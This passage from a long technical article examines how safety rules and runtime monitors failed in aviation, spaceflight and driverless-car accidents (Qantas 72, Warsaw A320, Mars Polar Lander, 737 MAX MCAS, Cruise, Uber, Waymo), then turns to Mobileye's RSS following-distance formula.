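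All versions of the software contained the error. Other functions in version 03 suppressed its effect, but changes in version 04, released in December 1998, exposed it again. On 29 August 2005 the FAA ordered airlines to go back to version 03. The manufacturer then wrote version 08 and tested it by making several components fail and restarting the unit. The ATSB also listed the lack of instructions for the crew as a safety factor. Boeing had provided no checklist for unreliable airspeed on the 777 because the ADIRU's redundancy was supposed to prevent the problem. Boeing added one in December 2006.

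### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when it pitched down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling. The fault again began in an ADIRU, but of a different make, and the A330 had three. A filter in the flight control computers let the bad data through.

The filter processed angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the A330's computers lower the nose when the measured angle gets too high. Each ADIRU supplied one measurement. Computers often use the median of three values, because one very wrong reading cannot move the median far. Airbus did not use the median for angle of attack because two of the sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong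 in the same way, which would make the median wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

The ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) sets out the rules that Airbus used instead:

- The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set threshold for more than one second, they rejected that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight.
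- For control, they used the average of values 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this average could change.
- If value 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, they ignored both and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took one new average of values 1 and 2, without comparing it with the median and without limiting the change. Normal operation then resumed.

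Airbus intended the last rule to ensure a fresh value before another hold could begin, because it judged that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre.

A single short spike does no harm under these rules, because it is over before the hold ends. A long one leads to rejection after a second. Further spikes during the hold have no effect either. The gap appears when one spike starts the hold and another is present at the moment it ends. Airbus reconstructed the first dive in a simulator, and the values that reproduced the recorded elevator movement were roughly these:

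| Time since first spike began | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s, first spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| First spike over, within 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s, second spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, new average |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

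The value at 1.2 seconds is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, or about 26°, although the median of the three sensors was still 2.3°. Neither spike lasted a full second, so the rule for rejecting a faulty unit never applied. The limit on rapid change did not apply to the jump upwards, but it then slowed the return to the correct value. Averaging also prevented another safeguard from acting, because it kept the value below 30°. Above that limit, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without one of the two functions that pushed the nose down.

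ADIRU 1 began to produce spikes at 04:40:26 UTC. At 04:42:27 the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees, of which 4 came from stall protection and 6 from a function that counters pitch-up at high speed. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the computers did not respond for almost two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its cruising height. A second, milder dive followed at 04:45:08, and the crew landed at Learmonth at 05:32. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and the ATSB found that they and the people out of their seats fared much worse.

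Airbus had written the functional requirements for the flight controls in SAO, a formal graphical language with exactly defined symbols and strict rules for connecting them. This reduced mistakes in translating requirements into software, and much of the code was generated automatically from the diagrams. Each flight control computer had two channels that checked each other's results, and separate teams wrote their software. But both teams worked from the same specification, so the second channel contained the same gap. The channels disagreed during the dives because they sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. This disabled some functions and would probably have prevented a long series of dives, but it happened too late to stop the first.

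Airbus introduced the gap while fixing an earlier problem. The filter's first version, copied from the A320, had no 1.2-second hold. On a test flight in December 1991, the sensors on one side were briefly wrong, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this and checked the new version by review, simulation and testing. Its safety assessment correctly recognized that false angle-of-attack data could cause a dive that the crew could not counteract. But the only cause the analysts found was two units failing together, which they calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They believed that the filter could withstand any failure of a single unit.

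The assessment classed such a dive as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and certification rules allowed a hazardous failure at most about once in ten million flight hours. The A330 and the related A340 had flown 28 million hours with one such event, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which met that requirement. This rate was about 36 times Airbus's own target, though a single event gives only a rough estimate.

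The ATSB was reluctant to attribute the accident to incomplete requirements. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have helped, but only someone who had already thought of the problem would have written it. The bureau placed more weight on the search for possible failures. The ADIRU manufacturer's analysis had not included this type of fault, and investigators never established what triggered it. The bureau thought engineers could probably have found the gap by systematically trying all types of input in each mode of the filter, especially when it switched modes.

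The ATSB (2011) describes a corrected filter that still averages values 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold. The filter also checks each sensor for oscillation and rejects a faulty one for the rest of the flight. Until the software was ready, crews were told to switch off an ADIRU that showed the warning signs.

### Warsaw: a landing that the logic did not recognise

An airliner's spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Its thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Both are useful on the ground and dangerous in the air, so software keeps them locked until it detects a landing.

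The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the A320's conditions in ordinary English. In symbols, the rule for the spoilers was

(left strut compressed AND right strut compressed) OR (left wheels above 72 knots AND right wheels above 72 knots).

The struts are the shock absorbers of the main landing gear, and each needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes to compress. The reversers could operate only if both struts were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

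Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a storm front crossed the airport. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual advised. They banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind the tower had reported, but by then the wind had become a tailwind. The aircraft touched down fast on a wet runway with its right wing low.

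The right main wheels touched at 15:33:48, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The nose wheel followed three seconds later. The pilots selected full reverse thrust and tried to brake, but nothing happened. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left wheels touched properly at 15:33:57, 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers were fully up two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power at 1,900 metres. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The instructor captain and one passenger died, and 51 people had serious injuries.

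The rule also accepted wheel speed as an alternative when the struts were only weakly compressed, but the light load on the wheels helped prevent both conditions from being met. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of this, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both struts. Even with the wings level, the spoilers would have stayed down for about four more seconds. The wheel-speed condition failed because the light load, worn tyres and standing water made the wheels slide over the surface without spinning up.

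Leyman, an engineer with past connections to Airbus, also modelled how far the aircraft would have run with one factor changed at a time. He had to guess some of the aerodynamic values, but his model closely reproduced the actual run. If one main wheel and the nose wheel had been enough to release the spoilers and reversers, as on the A330, the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,745 metres. If the crew had kept their speed to 20 knots above the reference value at a height of 50 feet, it would have stopped after about 2,700 metres. Either change would have stopped the aircraft just inside the runway and prevented the accident, and Leyman concluded that singling out one cause was pointless.

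The official investigators also criticized the crew. The pilots did not act when the cockpit display showed a tailwind above the aircraft's limit. They had switched off the weather radar, and they did not abandon the landing when the aircraft touched down late and fast.

Leyman learned through informal contacts that Lufthansa later advised pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus later introduced logic that removed part of the wing's lift as soon as the aircraft touched down.

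### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal in mid-air

The opposite error probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft was supposed to descend on rocket engines and shut them down as soon as it touched the ground, because continued thrust could tip it over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect contact.

The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces how the touchdown rules, which were ordinary written requirements, went wrong. The software was to read the sensors 100 times a second from early in the descent, to keep the processor load steady, but was not to use the readings until the lander was close to the ground. Two consecutive touchdown readings from any one leg would then count as a landing. The requirements did not explain that a leg could jolt its sensor and produce a false signal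 as it unfolded, and the programmers did not allow for this.

In the probable sequence, the legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, at an altitude of about 4.8 kilometres according to Spaceflight Now. At least one sensor produced a false signal long enough to cover two readings, and the software stored "touchdown" in memory. At 40 metres the software began to use the touchdown data. It first checked for sensors stuck in the touchdown position, but the false signal had ended long before, so the sensor passed. The "touchdown" value was still stored, so the software shut down the engines.

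The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after a fall of 40 metres its speed would have been

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

or nearly 50 miles per hour. The planned landing speed was about 2.4 metres per second. A single instruction to clear the stored value before using it would have prevented this, hence the headline of Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000).

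This explanation remains an inference, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The evidence comes from ground tests, in which the sensors gave false signals when engineers unfolded the legs of a development model and of the lander planned for 2001, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* calls this explanation the most probable but lists other causes that nobody could rule out, such as rough ground or the parachute settling over the lander.

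An earlier test could have exposed the fault. Technicians had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for a test that included unfolding the legs, so no false signal appeared. They corrected the wiring and repeated the touchdown part of the test without unfolding the legs again. Reviewers linked such omissions to how NASA ran the project. According to Warwick, they found that the lander and its companion orbiter were underfunded by about 30% from the start and had inexperienced managers. NASA corrected the software on the next lander, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

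### Why loosening one condition can invite the other error

The A320 demanded agreement between both sides of the aircraft, while the Mars lander accepted the word of any one leg. Each choice protects against one mistake at the price of the other. Suppose that a vehicle has two touchdown switches, and that each has a 1% chance of missing a real landing and a 1% chance of giving a false signal in flight, independently of the other. (These figures are invented.)

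| Rule | Chance of missing a real landing | Chance of a false landing in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Both switches must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Either switch is enough | 0.01% | 2% |

Loosening the Warsaw aircraft's landing rule to require contact from only one wheel could raise the spoilers after a brief bounce, just as the pilots are trying to climb away. If the Mars lander's rule had instead required contact from all three legs, one leg on uneven ground might not have pressed hard enough to close its switch, and the engines would have kept firing until the lander tipped over. The rule would then have failed to detect a real landing, as happened at Warsaw.

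Real failures are also less independent than the table assumes, and extra sensors help little when one event can affect all of them. At Warsaw, excess speed took weight off both struts and helped keep the wheels from spinning. On the lander, the same unfolding motion could jolt all three sensors, so even a rule requiring signals from all three legs might have failed.

The repairs partly avoided the trade-off. Clearing the lander's memory at 40 metres removes the false signal without making a real touchdown harder to detect. The A320 logic that Leyman describes matches the response to the strength of the evidence. At first contact, it removes some lift but leaves the aircraft able to climb away if the landing fails. Neither repair would have been obvious to an engineer who saw the problem only as a choice between "both" and "either".

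### MCAS and the pilots it assumed

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX is an automatic control function, not a runtime monitor. It is included here because it had a condition for acting and its design relied on assumptions about its sensor and about what pilots would do if it acted wrongly. The design of TCAS II version 7.0 similarly assumed that the crew of the aircraft carrying it would follow its advisory.

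The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. Under its rule, an ordinary engineering requirement, MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was too high. It turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. A pilot could stop this with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them if the measured angle was still too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

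Boeing's safety assessment rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", one level below the "hazardous" rating that Airbus had given to an unwanted dive in the A330. The lower rating required a less demanding safety analysis and made reliance on a single sensor acceptable under the certification rules. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly notice the unwanted movement, pull back, and use the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure and cut the electric power to the stabiliser.

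In September 2019 the NTSB reported how Boeing had tested this assumption. In a simulator, engineers had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but they had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and trigger airspeed and altitude alerts, so real pilots would face several apparent problems at once, whereas the test had covered only one. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for the combined effect of such alerts.

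Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stall warning began as the aircraft left the ground. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The first officer used less opposing trim, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and saved it by cutting power to the stabiliser. The procedure could therefore work, but that crew had help from an additional pilot in the cockpit.

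After the accident Boeing reminded airlines of that procedure. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, and its reading rose to about 75 degrees. The crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. The power came on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

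Investigators blamed more than the rule. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air accident, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, a repair shop's miscalibration of that sensor, incomplete records of the previous day's fault, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB commented that Ethiopia's final report on the second accident did not adequately address the crew's performance.

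The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, found in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, which made it hard for FAA staff to see its effects. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. During development, it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In 2020 the Democratic majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, so Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots years before the first accident.

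The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new software and compulsory simulator training. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it can no longer move the stabiliser beyond the point where a pilot can hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

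## What did the safety logic of driverless cars leave out?

The repaired MCAS leaves a pilot able to overrule it. A driverless car may carry nobody who can do that, so its software must also control what the car does after something goes wrong. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, correctly detected that it had hit something and then dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected an emergency, delayed braking for a second, as designed, and killed a pedestrian. Waymo, Google's sister company, has recalled its cars over how they handled school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes. None of the three companies is publicly known to have written the relevant rules in a formal language.

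### The crash at Fifth and Market

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side, which a woman had stepped onto against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking. It carried her forward for 1.7 seconds before she fell into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. The Nissan's driver fled.

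Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The pedestrian landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had commanded braking at that instant. The car commanded braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and had slowed by half a mile per hour when it hit her. Drivers usually need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent thought a human would probably have hit her too.

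Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the paths its software predicted for her and the Nissan already pointed to a collision between them. But the software compared each path only with the car's own route. It made no allowance for a crash in the next lane that might throw someone into the car's lane, so such a crash is an omitted hazard.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) adds that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was still in its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman, a safety engineer, considers this a possible violation of California law, which requires drivers approaching someone on a crossing to slow down or take any other action needed for safety.

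### Why the car moved again

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about 0.05 seconds later, with the pedestrian underneath.

The decision came from a collision detector, a runtime monitor that recognised impacts and chose the response. It registered a collision when its sensor data passed a threshold. It then estimated the severity, based partly on what the car had hit and whether the contact was at the front, rear, left or right. Depending on the result, the car either made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, or pulled over to the edge of the road in an "outermost lane stop".

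The detector estimated the point of contact from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The person was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, picked up only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the detector classified the collision as a side impact.

| What the software had to determine | Its answer | The truth |
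|---|---|---|
| Had the car hit something? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it a vehicle, or a person or small object? | Person or small object | Person |
| Where was the contact? | Side | Front |
| Was the car already in the outermost lane? | No | Yes |

The second answer was right, even though the software had repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian, because the detector treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The fourth was wrong because the car's map had a mislabelled lane edge. The car had in fact stopped in a lane where the pull-over rule would have let it stay.

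Instead the car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car eventually stopped because of wheel slip. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. At 5.8 seconds this put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for when a malfunction has reduced the car's ability to drive. The car stopped at 8.8 seconds, and the software still had not recognised that somebody was underneath. Koopman notes that without the wheel slip it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

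### A "minimal risk condition" with a person under the car

Exponent called mistaking the collision for a side impact the root cause of the second movement. This perception failure was, in specification terms, a false assumption about the sensors, because the detector relied on the tracked position being correct at the moment of contact.

The rule was also at fault because it let the car drive away after a supposed side impact with a person before that person had been located. Someone struck by the side of a car can also fall under its wheels, so the rule would have been dangerous even with a perfect detector. A rule that kept the car still until the software or a remote assistant had located the person would have prevented the dragging despite the bad tracking and map.

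Koopman criticizes the idea behind the rule. When a driverless car cannot continue normally, its fallback is supposed to bring it to a "minimal risk condition". The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal and that safety is explicitly outside the standard's scope. The definition also gives little guidance about the danger of getting to the stopping place. The Cruise car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a position that its rules ranked as better.

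Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. It should also wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps".

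A car that stays stopped after a collision can block traffic or an ambulance. Cruise had been heavily criticized for cars that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But waiting a minute or so after hitting what may be a person would rarely cause harm comparable to running that person over again.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman sees this as a reason to look for inadequacies in what a system is designed to do, as well as defects in how engineers built it. Exponent's published text describes the collision rules in prose and does not indicate that they were formal, although redactions hide much of the design.

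### The recall and the estimated risk

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise said it had tried to show officials the full video, but admitted that its staff had not pointed out what happened after the first stop.

Cruise meanwhile spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out whether the same thing could happen again. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. Even at a rate of one such collision every 10 million miles, they would more likely than not have driven that far without one. The recall covered all 950 copies of the driverless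 software with that collision detector.

Cruise said its corrected software would have kept the car still on 2 October. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation in January 2025, based on the recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) also records 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the investigation closed, so the corrected rule was never tested for long on public roads.

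### Tempe: a pedestrian with no predicted destination

Unlike Cruise's software, which moved a car too soon, Uber's braked too late. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was driving at night through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator in the driver's seat. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

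The software predicted an object's path from its type and its past movements. It assigned typical goals by type, so it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, but it assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing. It could still predict that a pedestrian elsewhere would walk across the road, but only from observed movement, and only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

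The software classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
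| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

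The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but none of these predictions showed her crossing until she was almost in front of the car. The designers could have foreseen pedestrians there, because the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path and signs told pedestrians not to cross. The city later counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch in one day, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number.

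### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation became an emergency under Uber's definition: avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

Uber's software was designed to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. During that time, the software would check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator would take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

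After the delay, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, the car was to sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, just before it hit the woman.

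Based on the speeds the NTSB reports, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even without the suppression, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour.

The prediction errors mattered more. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres while braking within Uber's own limits. These rough calculations assume the brakes responded without delay, but they suggest that removing the one-second rule alone would not have prevented the collision.

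Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact, and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking on the remaining one. It also found that drugs may have impaired the pedestrian's perception and judgement. The Volvo's factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians was designed to switch off while Uber's system was under test.

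After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and to brake up to its limit even when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The NTSB reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It describes the prediction and braking rules in prose, and there is no public evidence that Uber had written them formally.

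### Waymo: school buses and flooded roads

Waymo's recall filings identify more recent situations that its software mishandled. They describe the cars' behaviour in ordinary English and do not disclose whether the underlying rules are formal, hand-coded or learned from data. Formal driving rules exist, such as those for following distance, but the filings do not mention any.

A car must stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had also designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In symbols, which are not Waymo's, the two rules are roughly

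□ (bus signalling → stay stopped)

□ (obstructing a priority vehicle → move on)

A driverless car that has stopped for a school bus may also appear to be blocking it, and then the car cannot both stay stopped and clear the way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars classified themselves as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on while the bus was still signalling.

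The second rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it began to wrongly classify the cars as being in the way. The accelerometer fault in the Boeing 777 had likewise stayed hidden until an update changed other functions. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the problem but no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and by 17 November 2025 all of them had new software that no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus.

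The flood case is simpler because the car detected the danger but responded too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo immediately restricted driving at times and places where fast roads might flood, but it was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

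### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones in six events. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first would be a perception failure, and the second an error in how the rules were ordered.

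Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway driving in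 its other markets and said it was working with the state to resume.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. One of the two still had no fix at the end of the month. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had already updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that a few days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

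The known incidents are few for the size of the fleet. Waymo's filings list about a dozen incidents involving school buses and about a dozen involving the freeway closures of April and May, among more than 3,000 cars. By November the company was operating in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins said the company's data confirm that it is making roads safer by reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. The spokesperson gave no crash rate, and even a low overall rate would reveal little about how the cars behave at a coned-off lane or beside a school bus, because such situations make up only a small part of their driving.

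## Is a mathematically proved following distance safe on a real road?

The public accounts of those crashes and recalls describe the cars' rules only in prose. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published formal rules. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), includes an equation for the minimum following distance and a proof that a car obeying the rule will never hit the car in front. The proof is valid for cars and roads that match its assumptions. One assumption is easy to miss because it appears only in the middle of the proof. Others concern how hard each car can brake, which nobody knows exactly on a real road.

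### What RSS is for

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted an alternative to proving safety by test driving. They estimated that human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving, and that society would expect driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software could mean repeating the test.

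No rule can keep a car out of every accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot escape if they close in. RSS is therefore designed so that a car never causes an accident. In RSS, the legal idea of a "duty of care" becomes five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The designers also wanted the rules to allow normal driving, because a car that prepared for everything other drivers might do could hardly move.

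Each car may therefore assume that others behave reasonably, for example that the car in front will not brake harder than a set limit. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends this style of proof to junctions, warns that assuming reasonable behavior may be too strong. It notes that the assumption also covers pedestrians, and the pedestrians whom the Uber and Cruise cars hit were not crossing as traffic rules expect.

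RSS still improves on simpler rules. Automatic emergency braking usually acts when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below about two seconds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car doing 10 metres per second, three centimetres behind another doing 9.99. The time to collision is three seconds, so the car counts as safe. RSS instead bases the safe distance on what would happen if the front car suddenly braked.

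### The following-distance formula

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)}

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts braking
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that delay
- b_r is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards
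- b_f is the hardest braking that the front car will apply.

Mobileye writes the last three as a_max,accel, a_min,brake and a_max,brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, in the worst case where it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while braking.

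*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) cites typical values of 0.3 seconds for the delay and, in metres per second squared, 2 for a, 4 for b_r and 8 for b_f. For two cars at 25 metres per second, or 56 miles per hour, these values give a gap of about 50 metres, close to what the two-second rule gives.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within the response time, at b_r or harder, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof uses induction to show that if the car starts at a safe distance, every period in which the gap is too short ends without a collision. Hasuo shows that this rule fits the Simplex architecture, with the formula as the switching condition and braking as the fallback.

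### A collision before either car stops

The formula compares where the two cars stop. In a joint project with Intel, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*) found that the cars can collide before they stop, even when the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

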